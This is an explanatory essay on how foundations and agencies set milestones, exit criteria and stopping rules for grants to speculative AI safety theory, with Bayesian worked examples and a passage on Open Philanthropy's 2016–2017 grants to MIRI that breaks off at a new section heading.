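# Milestones and exit criteria for grants to speculative AI safety theory

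## What a funder of safety theory must decide

Research on AI safety aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In the mathematical part of this research, people define what it would mean for a machine to reason or choose well, then try to prove theorems about machines that fit the definition. These theorems may not be useful for years, if ever, and a charitable foundation or a government agency usually pays for the work in the meantime. That funder must eventually decide whether to continue. It can decide when the money runs out, based on the impression the researchers have made by then, or it can write down at the start which results or events will lead it to continue and which will lead it to stop.

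### The research and its funders

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself. Its researchers hope it will help make advanced AI safe. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that tests alone cannot justify trust in a machine more capable than its builders, because it may find plans that no tester imagined, and that the builders also need an exact statement of the problem it should solve. They compared this to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can build that tree, but a programmer without the idea of it would struggle to explain why any practical shortcut deserved confidence.

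One problem on their agenda is logical uncertainty. Suppose a closed box holds a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person may know every lever in the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance because it assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows everything that follows from its design. Mathematicians are in the same position with a statement that nobody has proved or refuted. They know the axioms, which may well settle the matter, but they can only give odds.

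*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that gives such odds for every statement in a formal language and revises them as it computes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a stock market. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell. Very roughly, the reasoner meets the standard if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (fast enough, in theory, for a computer to carry out) can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited sum. If a reasoner kept charging 30 cents for shares in a recognisable family of statements that always turned out to be provable, a trader who noticed could buy every one and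 make unlimited profits. A reasoner that meets the standard therefore has to learn the pattern eventually.

These authors all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for some years mainly wrote and spoke about the problems advanced AI might bring. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, which it described as more like pure mathematics than software engineering.

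Open Philanthropy, which made grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Most of the decisions that matter here were made under the older name.

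The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a much older and larger funder. The US Department of Defense created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to protect the country from further technological surprises. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) puts its budget at $3 billion a year and its number of programme managers at roughly 100. A programme manager designs a programme, picks its projects and may change or end them. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* gives the term as two years, with a possible extension to four. Other American agencies have copied this arrangement, including ARPA-E, which has funded energy technology since 2009.

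Britain's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body with considerable independence from its sponsoring ministry. The government allocated it at least £1 billion in June 2025, and ARIA expects its effects to show over decades. It calls its programme managers Programme Directors. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million for mathematical tools that AI systems can use to prove that software and control systems are correct.

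### The terms, and an invented grant

Suppose a foundation offers a small institute $900,000 over three years so that two mathematicians and a student can improve on the 2016 logical induction algorithm. That algorithm guarantees fully coherent beliefs only in the limit of unlimited time. The team wants a method whose error, on some useful class of statements, falls below a stated bound after a number of steps they can calculate beforehand.

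A *milestone* is a result or event, set in advance with a due date, that a funder uses to judge a project's progress. For example, the foundation and the team might agree that by the end of month 18 the team will have written a proof that such a method exists for at least one class of statements on a list drawn up at the start, or a proof that none can exist for any of them. If month 18 ends without either proof, the foundation knows that the project is behind, but the milestone alone doesn't commit it to any action.

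An *exit criterion* is a condition, written before the money is spent, under which the funder will stop or wind down support. The foundation might write, "We will withhold the remaining $450,000 if the team has no proof by month 18 and at least two of three mathematicians, chosen jointly with the team, find no partial result worth building on." Exit criteria can also concern events other than results, such as the departure of both of the team's mathematicians or a solution from a rival group.

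A *go/no-go milestone* ends the project if the team misses it. The foundation can create one by removing the three readers and ending funding if there is no proof by month 18. This rule is simpler to apply and harder to dispute, but it treats a team that is one lemma short of a proof the same as a team that has made no progress.

*General support* is money that an organisation may spend as it sees fit, tied to no project or result. If the foundation gave its $900,000 this way, the institute could put the mathematicians on logical induction, move them to something better in the second year, or spend the money on building repairs. The foundation would have no say in the work while the money lasted, but it could still decline to renew the grant, and it could write down beforehand what would make it decline.

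An *exit grant* is a last grant that gives the recipient time to find other money or close in an orderly way. In the invented case, it might be $100,000 to cover six months of salaries. Open Philanthropy made a $150,000 exit grant to Future of Research, a group that works to improve how science operates, because it had focused less on science policy than it expected and no longer thought it could evaluate the group's work properly. A funder can therefore make an exit grant without passing judgment on the recipient. ARIA offers students a similar protection. If it has agreed to fund a doctorate for its full length but ends the project early, it keeps paying the student.

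### Why theory is hard to stop well

An engineering project usually produces something measurable. In 2010 ARPA-E opened a programme on storing electricity for the grid, called GRIDS, and would consider only proposals that projected a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, so everyone involved could see how far a given battery was from the target. The invented grant has a test too, since a competent mathematician can check a proof, but that test covers only half of what the foundation wants to know. A correct proof of a theorem with no bearing on real AI systems does nothing for safety. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, it therefore asked separately how much progress the agenda had made and how relevant the agenda was. Milestones for theory work nearly always concern progress, so a team could hit every one of them on an agenda that was irrelevant from the start.

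Soares and Fallenstein expected that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, and they held that their results would help whether it came in ten years or in a hundred. If it is decades away, the only decisive test of the work will come long after a funder has made its last decision about it. They also worried that powerful systems might arrive well before the tools for using them safely, and a theorem that comes too late for those systems loses most of its value. A funder therefore has to judge whether the work is fast enough as well as sound, without knowing the deadline.

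Few people are qualified to judge speculative AI safety theory. Open Philanthropy recruited eight academics to review MIRI's papers alongside its own technical advisers, and for one paper it could find only one outside reviewer with the right background. Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion than was available, whether or not the research had made substantial progress. If that is right, a lukewarm review is just as likely if the agenda is sound as if it is not, so it should not change anyone's opinion. But researchers on a hopeless agenda could make the same prediction just as sincerely. Before awarding a grant, a funder who accepts the prediction therefore needs the researchers to name some other observation that would differ depending on whether the agenda is sound.

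Finally, a proof that a goal is impossible can be a useful result. Soares and Fallenstein recount that Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable starting set of probabilities for logical statements, and that Sawin and Demski then proved in 2013 that no computer can even approximate it. A progress report that counted only usable methods would have recorded nothing, yet the proof spared other researchers the attempt. An engineer who misses a cost target seldom knows whether another six months would have been enough, whereas an impossibility proof settles the question permanently. The milestone in the invented grant therefore counts a proof in either direction.

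An impossibility proof settles only the exact question asked. Researchers can weaken the definition and try again, and sometimes they should. Three years after Sawin and Demski's proof, Garrabrant and colleagues had a computable algorithm that met a different standard. But researchers can also keep a failed agenda going indefinitely this way. An impossibility proof shows that the team is competent and honest. It doesn't settle whether the foundation should pay for work on the next definition.

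### Two errors

A funder can stop a sound agenda too early, or it can pay for an unsound one too long.

A funder that stops too early loses the results that the agenda would have produced. In most sciences another funder might pick up the work, so the loss is partly a delay. But Open Philanthropy expected MIRI's research to draw less money from traditional sources than most other work it could support, and gave this as a reason to fund the research despite strong reservations. Stopping can also be hard to reverse. If the two mathematicians in the invented case take jobs elsewhere at month 18, a foundation that changes its mind at month 30 cannot restart the project just by restoring the money, because they never wrote down much of what they understood about the problem.

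In the example, paying for too long costs the funder the $450,000 for the second half of the grant. It also takes up eighteen months of work by three people who could do something else, which may be the greater loss in a small field. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* acknowledges that many of its science grants end without materially advancing their field and that some projects stall or never finish. A company that makes no profit eventually runs out of money, as Coefficient Giving observed when it announced its new name, but nothing outside a philanthropic funder corrects its mistakes in this way, so a loyal funder can keep an unsound agenda going for as long as the funder exists.

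Funding an unsound project for too long is also easier to notice than ending a sound one too early. Years of payment without a theorem are recorded in reports and invoices, but no critic will bring up a theorem that went unproved because the grant ended. A funder that learns only from its visible mistakes will therefore tend to stop grants too early. Tightening an exit criterion cannot reduce both mistakes, because a stricter condition ends more sound projects as well as more unsound ones. To reduce both, the funder needs better evidence about which projects are sound.

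### Free hands or a manager

Funders have two well-developed answers to all this, each with serious advocates.

One approach is to choose good people and leave them free. Open Philanthropy made the case for this in 2016, calling it hits-based giving. On this view, a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does, and they make up for many failures. A $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much, in expectation, as one that is certain to prevent 500. The best opportunities look odd to most experts, since otherwise someone would already have funded them. Decisions should therefore rest with whoever understands the work most deeply, and the essay recommends supporting strong leaders with few or no conditions. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American funder of biomedical research, has long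 described the same idea as "people, not projects". The argument is especially strong for theory. If hardly anyone outside the team can judge the mathematics, a milestone set from outside is a guess by someone who knows less than the team, and the team will spend its time trying to meet it.

The reasoning behind hits-based giving helps a funder decide when to start a long shot, but it is much less help in deciding when to give one up. A project that had a 10% chance of success at the outset may have a 2% chance after three years without results, so the case for the first grant does not justify the fourth. Coefficient Giving's current statement of hits-based giving now partly addresses this problem. The funder still does not demand strong evidence beforehand, but it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, and it turns down a project if it is unsure what success would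 look like.

The other answer is to appoint a manager who sets targets and can cut funding. Its supporters argue that a funder can take bigger risks at the start if it can stop a project without losing much. Azoulay and colleagues compare the manager's powers to financial options, because the right to delay, expand, switch or abandon a project is worth more when the project is more uncertain. ARPA-E's programme directors could back proposals that divided the reviewers because they could end those that went badly. To the objection that tight control stifles exploration, supporters reply that the manager does the exploring, with the freedom to choose the problem, pick competing approaches to it and move money between them as results come in. ARIA's *The Creator experience* warns the researchers it funds that 30 to 50% of projects may see major changes of direction, including closure. ARIA wants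 the most uncertain part of each project tackled first, and places a high value on discovering that an approach will not work.

Azoulay and colleagues admire this model but doubt that it suits every kind of research. They argue that it needs a mission with quantifiable goals and sub-goals, and so fits basic research badly, because sub-goals there are often hard to define. They also suspect that its parts work only as a set. A foundation that borrows the milestones without hiring anyone who has the knowledge and authority to revise them may get the rigidity without the judgement. For the invented grant, the foundation would have to find a person who can follow the proofs, will take a temporary job away from research, and can tell at month 18 whether a team without a theorem is stuck or nearly there.

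## A stopping rule worked through with numbers

A foundation can work out a stopping date before it awards a grant if it guesses four numbers. Suppose it is considering a theory agenda that costs £1m a year (*c*). It thinks there is a 20% chance (*p*) that the agenda is sound, meaning that it can produce a breakthrough that makes advanced AI safer. If the agenda is sound, breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.25 a year (*r*), which means an average wait of four years and a 22% chance in any single year. The foundation values a breakthrough at £40m (*V*), and the grant ends when one arrives.

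### Learning from silence

Of 1,000 agendas like this, 200 would be sound. In the first year, about 44 of the sound ones would produce a breakthrough and none of the unsound ones would. That would leave 956 agendas without a breakthrough, of which 156 are sound, so the chance that one of these is sound falls from 20% to 16%. Even if the team worked hard and well all year, the foundation should be less confident after a year without a breakthrough, because that result is more common among unsound agendas.

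Bayes' rule gives the general result. A sound agenda stays silent for *t* years with probability e^(−*rt*), and an unsound one is certain to, so after *t* silent years the foundation's belief should be

*p*(*t*) = *p*e^(−*rt*) / (*p*e^(−*rt*) + 1 − *p*).

In the example, belief falls to 0.13 after two years and 0.11 after three.

Over a short period, funding costs *c* a year and brings an expected gain of *p* × *r* × *V* a year. These are equal when

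*p* = *c* / (*rV*),

which is 1 / (0.25 × 40), or 0.10. The foundation should stop there. It doesn't need to look further ahead, because belief can only fall while the silence lasts, so if next month isn't worth its cost then no later month will be. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, use nearly the same rule and point out that the discount rate drops out of it. If the benefits of a breakthrough would come long after the proof, though, the foundation should discount them when it sets *V*.

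Putting the two formulas together gives the stopping date:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*rV*/*c* − 1) ].

With these numbers, the stopping time is about 3.2 years. The foundation could write the exit criterion as "We will stop after 39 months if there has been no breakthrough." If a breakthrough were worth only £20m, the threshold would be 0.20, the same as the initial belief. The first day of funding would just break even and every later day would lose money, so the foundation should not make the grant.

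When the foundation stops funding an agenda, there is still a one in ten chance that the agenda is sound. Of all sound agendas, 44% would have produced no breakthrough by 3.2 years and would lose their funding. The foundation accepts this because it can't tell these agendas from unsound ones, and continuing to fund both would cost more than the extra breakthroughs are worth.

Most of the economics behind this comes from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005). In that model, players divide their effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that either produces rewards at random times or never produces any. While no reward arrives, the probability that the risky option is good falls exactly as above. But a good risky option keeps producing rewards after the first, so a first success also shows that more can be expected. A player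 should therefore keep trying for a while after the next month's expected reward has fallen below the safe option's return.

Allowing for repeated breakthroughs can change the stopping point considerably. Suppose a sound agenda would produce a £40m breakthrough every four years on average, indefinitely, and the foundation discounts the future at 5% a year. The formula of Keller and colleagues then puts the stopping belief at about 0.018, and the foundation should wait more than ten years before stopping. An endless supply of breakthroughs is an extreme assumption, but a theorem that opens up a field does lead to further results, so *V* needs to include the value of that later work.

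Keller and colleagues also study what happens when several players can see each other's results. Each has a reason to let the others run the experiment. In the equilibrium where all of them behave alike, they stop when their belief falls to the level at which a player acting alone would stop, although the group would do better to continue longer. Two foundations that follow the same small field could stop too early for the same reason.

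### Adding a milestone

So far the foundation has learned only from the absence of the final result. Suppose it also sets a milestone for the end of year 2, such as proving a particular lemma, and that sound agendas pass 70% of the time and unsound ones 30%. Assume too that sound agendas that pass are no closer to a breakthrough than sound agendas that fail.

Just before the milestone, the foundation's belief that an agenda is sound is about 0.13. Out of 1,000 agendas that are still silent, 132 are sound and 868 are unsound. About 92 of the sound ones and 260 of the unsound ones pass the milestone, so belief rises to about 0.26 after a pass and falls to about 0.06 after a failure. A pass justifies funding about 4.6 more years of silence. After a failure, belief is well below the threshold of 0.10, so the foundation should stop funding at once.

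Suppose the lemma is a poorer test, which sound agendas pass 55% of the time and unsound ones 45%. After a failure, belief is still 0.11, so funding continues, though the foundation would now stop after about five more months instead of fifteen. If the foundation made this a go/no-go milestone, it would end grants that by its own estimates it should continue. A milestone can trigger a stop only if its result can move belief across the threshold. At year 2, failure must be at least 1.36 times as likely for an unsound agenda as for a sound one, as with pass rates of roughly 58% and 42%. By year 3, belief is so close to the threshold that failing even the poorer test would be enough to stop funding.

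By the same arithmetic, the grant has an expected net value of £1.4m without a milestone and £2.2m with the 70/30 milestone. When the grant begins, the foundation should therefore be willing to pay up to about £0.8m for that milestone. The 55/45 milestone is worth only about £60,000.

Most of the gain comes from reducing a mistake that nobody notices, which is ending funding for sound agendas. The share of sound agendas that lose their funding falls from 44% to 32%. The average time spent on an unsound agenda rises slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 years, because those that pass by luck get a long extension.

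An easy milestone is of little use, even if failing it would justify stopping the grant. Suppose 95% of sound agendas pass and 90% of unsound ones do. A failure then lowers the probability that the agenda is sound to 0.07, which is low enough to stop. But fewer than one team in ten fails, so the milestone is worth only about £45,000. A team that helps to write its own go/no-go milestone has a clear reason to prefer an easy one.

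When a team passes can also be informative. In Wolf (2018), *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, both good and bad projects can reach the first stage, but good ones tend to reach it sooner, so the best contract gives a team more time for the second stage if it passes the first early. A foundation could copy this by letting the team submit its lemma at any time and granting a longer extension for an earlier pass.

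### Paying in stages

The threshold of 0.10 assumes that the foundation has nothing to wait for except the breakthrough. If a good test is coming soon, it can be worth continuing below the threshold. Suppose the 70/30 milestone is due at the end of year 4 instead of year 2. Under the simple rule, the foundation would stop at 3.2 years, but it would do better by about £230,000 if it kept paying until the milestone and decided then.

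A test can make a grant worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. If a breakthrough is worth only £20m, the foundation should decline the grant when silence will be its only evidence. With a 70/30 milestone at month 12, the grant has an expected value of about £120,000. The foundation takes a small expected loss on the first year, stops if the team fails, and makes the loss back on the teams that pass. If the milestone comes at month 24, the foundation spends too much before it learns anything, and the grant has an expected loss. If the foundation won't stop after a failure, it has an expected loss regardless of when the milestone falls.

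Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out this reasoning in general form. In their main model, a project yields nothing until its last stage is complete. The funder pays as it goes, learns more at each stage about how large the final benefit will be, and can quit at any point. They show that it can be right to begin or continue a project whose expected benefit is smaller than the expected cost of finishing it. In one of their examples, an oil field would probably lose money if developed, but a cheap seismic test may still be worth buying because the company will build the rig only if the test is encouraging.

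Under the formula, a funder should accept a lower expected benefit when the possible benefits are more spread out. Once the standard deviation of the benefit reaches about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is zero. If finishing is expected to cost another £4m, that threshold is about £5m. The funder can take this risk because it will drop out before it has to accept a bad outcome.

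Roberts and Weitzman also conclude that when the funder can choose the order of the stages, it should begin with those that give the most information for their cost. This supports ARIA's preference for tackling the most uncertain part of a project first, provided the funder also weighs cost. If the most uncertain part of a theory agenda is a conjecture that will take four years to settle, but a month's work could show whether the definitions apply to any real system, the month's work should come first.

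Their formula doesn't suit pure theory very well. They assume that evidence arrives steadily in small amounts, and they leave sudden breakthroughs out of their analysis. A proof often arrives all at once, after a long period in which outsiders could see very little. But the argument for buying information before committing the rest of the money doesn't depend on that assumption, as the £20m case shows.

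### When only the researchers can see progress

The milestone is useful only if the foundation can tell whether the team has met it. A complete written proof can settle this. But theorists often believe, with good reason, that they have found the right approach long before they can prove anything, and an outsider has to take their word for it.

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a funder in this position. The project needs two breakthroughs, the first visible only to the researcher and the second visible to everyone. The researcher can also quietly spend the money on something else, such as a pet project.

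In this model both sides know from the start that the project is good. A lack of reported success therefore gives the funder no reason to doubt it, and a funder who could supervise the work directly would never stop funding it. The deadline exists only to keep the researcher working. A longer deadline makes success more likely, but it also raises the reward the funder has to offer for success.

Green and Taylor give a formula for the best deadline for a project that needs only one breakthrough. With the numbers used here, the formula gives 8.8 years if the researcher values each diverted pound as much as the funder does. Even in that worst case, the risk of diversion alone would justify a much later deadline than the 3.2 years based on doubts about soundness.

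When a project needs two breakthroughs, a single final deadline works badly. As it approaches, a researcher who hasn't made the first breakthrough sees little chance of making both and stops trying. The funder can't fix this just by cutting off anyone who reports no progress, because researchers would then claim progress they hadn't made.

The best contract instead guarantees funding up to a soft deadline. If the project is unfinished by then, the funder asks whether the researcher has made the first breakthrough. A researcher who says yes gets a short, fixed period to finish. One who says no goes on probation, during which the funder may randomly cancel the project at any time. If the researcher reports a breakthrough before the project is cancelled, the same short period begins.

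This arrangement gives researchers a reason to report progress honestly. A researcher who has made the first breakthrough needs only one more and prefers a short fixed period to the risk of cancellation. A researcher who hasn't made it gains nothing by claiming to, since the fixed period is unlikely to be long enough for two breakthroughs. The average time to cancellation on probation equals the length of the fixed period, so if researchers who claim progress get one year, those on probation should face about an 8% chance of cancellation each month.

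Green and Taylor also find that the funder gains from making progress reports slightly costly to submit, which is a modest defence of paperwork.

A charitable foundation would struggle to copy the whole contract. The contract rewards the researcher for finishing, with a smaller reward for finishing later, whereas a grant to a non-profit mostly pays salaries. The funder must also carry out the random cancellation even if it has come to like the team. In a related model of projects that suffer setbacks, Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that a sponsor who can't commit to random cancellation gives the contractor more time. Green and Taylor suggest that the funder could secretly draw the cancellation date in advance, and a foundation could leave that date with a third party. They know of no funder that openly uses random deadlines, although many have vague penalties for late reports that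 might have a similar effect.

For theory, it may be easier to make progress visible. If the milestone is a written lemma, the team can't pass by claiming to be close. But the team may then choose lemmas it can finish on time over ideas it thinks are better. None of these models includes that choice of ideas, which is central to Gustavo Manso's theory of tolerance for early failure.

### How far the stopping date moves

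All the inputs to the example are guesses. The table shows how many years the foundation should keep funding the work without a breakthrough, for different starting beliefs and breakthrough rates, with *V* still at £40m, *c* at £1m and no milestone.

| Starting belief | *r* = 0.15 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.50 | *r* = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no grant | no grant | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
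| 0.30 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

The stopping time depends heavily on the starting belief. At a breakthrough rate of 0.25, someone who starts with a belief of 0.20 should stop after 3.2 years, and someone who starts at 0.40 should stop after 7.2 years. Two well-informed people could easily start with those beliefs about the same agenda, and nobody has a record of many similar agendas that could settle which is right.

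Doubling the breakthrough rate *r* from 0.25 to 0.50 halves the threshold but, with a starting belief of 0.20, hardly changes the stopping date. Halac and colleagues explain why in terms of a researcher's ability. A more able researcher makes each month of work more valuable, but a month without a breakthrough from that researcher is also stronger evidence against the project. As *r* rises, the stopping date therefore first gets later and then earlier. A foundation that is unsure whether *r* is 0.25 or 0.50 doesn't need to settle the question. It does need to rule out very low rates, because at 0.10 the threshold is 0.25, which is above the starting belief, and the foundation shouldn't make the grant.

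A constant breakthrough rate is doubtful. A new team may spend its first year learning the problem, with no real chance of a breakthrough. The lack of a breakthrough that year is therefore uninformative, so the stopping date moves from 3.2 to 4.2 years. The extra year costs £1m, which reduces the expected value of the grant from £1.4m to £0.4m. If the team needs two such years, the foundation shouldn't fund it on these numbers.

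An agenda can also be more or less sound. Suppose the 20% chance is made up of a 10% chance of a fast agenda, with a breakthrough rate of 0.40, and a 10% chance of a slow one, with a rate of 0.10. The average rate is still 0.25, but the foundation should now stop after about 2.4 years. At that point there is still a 13% chance that the agenda is sound to some degree, but this isn't enough to justify renewal. About two-thirds of that chance belongs to the slow kind, which produces breakthroughs so rarely that the expected gain from continuing no longer covers the £1m a year.

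Partial results, by contrast, usually justify stopping later. If the team's lemmas, failed approaches and trained students are worth £0.3m a year whatever happens to the agenda, the net cost of continuing is £0.7m a year, so the threshold falls to 0.07 and the stopping date moves to 4.8 years. But the foundation must not then count the same lemmas as strong evidence of soundness, since it has assumed that an unsound agenda would produce them too.

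The milestone has a similar problem of double counting. If a sound but slow agenda tends both to miss the lemma and to take longer to reach the breakthrough, missing the lemma and going two years without a breakthrough are partly the same evidence, and the foundation will be too pessimistic if it treats them as independent. The pass rates are also hard to estimate. ARPA-E can check its judgment against data on its past projects, but a funder of safety theory may wait decades to learn which agendas were sound.

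The most troublesome input is *V*. If a breakthrough is worth £400m, the foundation should wait almost 13 years, and if it is worth £4bn, 22 years. Someone who thinks a theorem could help prevent a catastrophe might defend either figure, and under the rule the foundation would then almost never stop.

The best reply is to apply the same optimism to the alternatives. *c* should measure the good that the money would do elsewhere, and other grants for AI safety may also help to prevent a catastrophe. If the foundation's next-best grant does £2 of good for every £1 spent, then *c* is £2m and the threshold in the original example doubles to 0.20. If *V* and *c* both rise tenfold, the stopping date doesn't change. The foundation should therefore estimate the two together and write both down before the first payment. Otherwise, a programme officer who likes the team at year 3 can raise *V* from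 £40m to £60m, which is easy to justify and delays the stopping date by almost two years.

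## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2020

When Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, it published what it would want to see before continuing its support, but it did not estimate a breakthrough rate or set a stopping date. Readers can compare those conditions with its later decisions. It made three more grants in four years, and by 2020 MIRI was receiving almost nine times as much per year as at the start.

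### The first grant

MIRI chose five of its recent results on agent foundations for review. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, to learn what an extra researcher would add. Four technical advisers and the eight academics read the papers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours on the agenda, and then staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder might support. It described the combined output as roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers broadly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI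 within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. If it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have given about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, and MIRI could have hired four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could defend any annual amount between nothing and $1.5 million, and they chose the one that would best signal their attitude. The grant was also close to what they expected to give fairly strong academic groups in the same field.

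Open Philanthropy had several reasons for giving MIRI anything. It did not fully trust its own verdict, partly because Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. It expected the grant to bring more people into a very small field and to sustain an unusually pessimistic school of thought there. MIRI had just begun a second agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, which might go better. MIRI had also been writing since 2001 about how to give a machine goals that match human values, when hardly anyone else was, and had helped other useful groups get started. Its senior staff had put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy felt it owed them something for that.

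Only some of these reasons could weaken with time. If the second agenda produced nothing, there would be less reason to hope for results from it. But MIRI's early writing on human values would be as good a reason for a grant in 2030 as it was in 2016. A funder that gives credit for past work needs to decide how much that work is worth in total, or the same work will count in favor of every renewal.

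### Could MIRI have failed the conditions?

Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant after one year. It thought that a longer period would be a fairer test of its main doubts, and that steady support would help MIRI plan. After two years it would probably carry out a deeper reassessment. To renew at that point, it would "likely need to see" some of the following, which it joined with "and/or":

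- a stronger and more easily evaluated case that the agent foundations research was relevant;
- impressive results from the machine learning agenda;
- new positive impact "along some other dimension".

Because the criteria were joined by "and/or", meeting any one of them was enough. The first two could plainly have failed, since two years might have passed without a better argument for the agenda's relevance, and the new research programme might have produced nothing impressive. The third was much harder to fail because the funder specified no dimension or amount. In its reasons for the 2016 grant, the funder had already credited MIRI with inspiring researchers and helping other organisations, so a workshop that drew one able mathematician into the field might have counted. To fail the third criterion, MIRI would have had to spend two years and about $4 million without doing any noticeable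 good. That was possible, but the funder would probably not have made the first grant if it had thought this at all likely.

A hypothetical example shows how much the third condition weakens the test. Suppose an unsound agenda has a 20% chance of meeting each of the first two conditions, while a sound agenda has a 60% chance of meeting the first and a 40% chance of meeting the second. If the chances are independent, 36% of unsound agendas and 76% of sound ones would meet at least one condition, so a pass would roughly double the odds that an agenda is sound. Adding a third condition, which 70% of unsound agendas and 80% of sound ones would meet, raises the pass rates to 81% and 95%. A pass would then raise the odds by less than a fifth. Failures would still be informative, but rare.

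The word "likely" loosened the conditions further, because Open Philanthropy had not promised to stop funding MIRI even if it failed all three. Open Philanthropy also did not name anyone to judge whether a result was impressive, or say how a strong case for relevance would differ from one that was merely better. The conditions were closer to a prediction of Open Philanthropy's own future opinion than to exit criteria.

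The funder was firmer elsewhere in its account of the grant, where it said it was unlikely to keep renewing support two to three years later unless it saw a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable. Other benefits would not be enough to meet this condition. If MIRI had trained many researchers but proved nothing of interest, it would have satisfied the list but not this condition, and the funder did not say which took priority. The condition would have made an adequate exit criterion if the funder had named someone to judge it and promised to act on the verdict.

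The review also implied an exit criterion that the funder did not write down. If the work was especially unlikely to help should deep learning lead quickly to transformative AI, then evidence for that outcome should have counted against renewal, however good the theorems were. The funder could have asked its advisers to estimate the probability of that outcome in 2016 and again before each renewal, and set a probability at which it would stop funding the work. MIRI's staff could not have influenced the estimate by choosing easier problems. This concern does not appear again in the public accounts of the three later grants.

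### Renewal a year later

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to MIRI and raised it to $3.75 million over three years. It explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that it had acted sooner than expected, mainly because a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and at least one close adviser to the funder and the machine learning community generally considered the reviewer outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work.

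On balance, its technical advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But it wrote that the case for a weaker claim, that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", now looked much stronger. It added that it would not normally make such a grant to a laboratory based on one review, and that this review mattered because of everything else it already liked about MIRI.

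This ground for renewal is hard to match to the 2016 list. The first item on the list was a better case that the research was relevant to safety. The funder described the new review mainly as an answer to its difficulty in judging technical quality, although a reviewer who cares about safety presumably had some view of relevance too. The funder did not mention results from the machine learning agenda. Strictly, the list did not yet apply, since the funder had attached it to the reassessment after two years and had promised only a strong chance of renewal after one. But the new grant ran for three years, to October 2020, so the funder had already committed the money by 2018, when it was due to decide whether to continue.

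One enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if the funder asked several researchers and only one was enthusiastic. Suppose an outstanding researcher has a 40% chance of being excited by a sound agenda and a 10% chance of being excited by an unsound one. If the funder asks one researcher, who is excited, the odds that the agenda is sound rise fourfold. If it asks seven and exactly one is excited, the odds fall to about a third of their original value, because the other six answers count against the agenda. Open Philanthropy did not publish how many people had assessed logical induction. The 2016 academic reviewers had read other papers, so their verdicts are not direct evidence about logical induction.

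One could reasonably defend giving the one review extra weight, because the calculation treats the seven researchers as interchangeable and they may not be. If most readers lack the background to see what a result is for, their indifference is weak evidence against the result, and an informed enthusiast outweighs several of them. Christiano's relative optimism is consistent with this. But an informed reviewer may have spent so long on the subject because they were already enthusiastic about it. A funder can guard against this by choosing its reviewers, and the weight it will give each, before it knows what they think.

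The result that won over the reviewer also predated the grant. It was the fifth item in the 2016 review, a result MIRI had presented in person to Dewey and Christiano and asked the funder to keep confidential. No outside academic could read it because MIRI had not written it up. The renewal therefore rested largely on a discovery the grant had not funded. The first $500,000 may have helped MIRI finish the paper and develop the idea, but the funder did not mention any other result from that year in its public reasons for renewing.

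Part of the increase was unrelated to MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made few other grants in the field. By late 2017 it had made several more and was less worried. It now aimed to supply about half of MIRI's budget.

### Two grants sized by a committee

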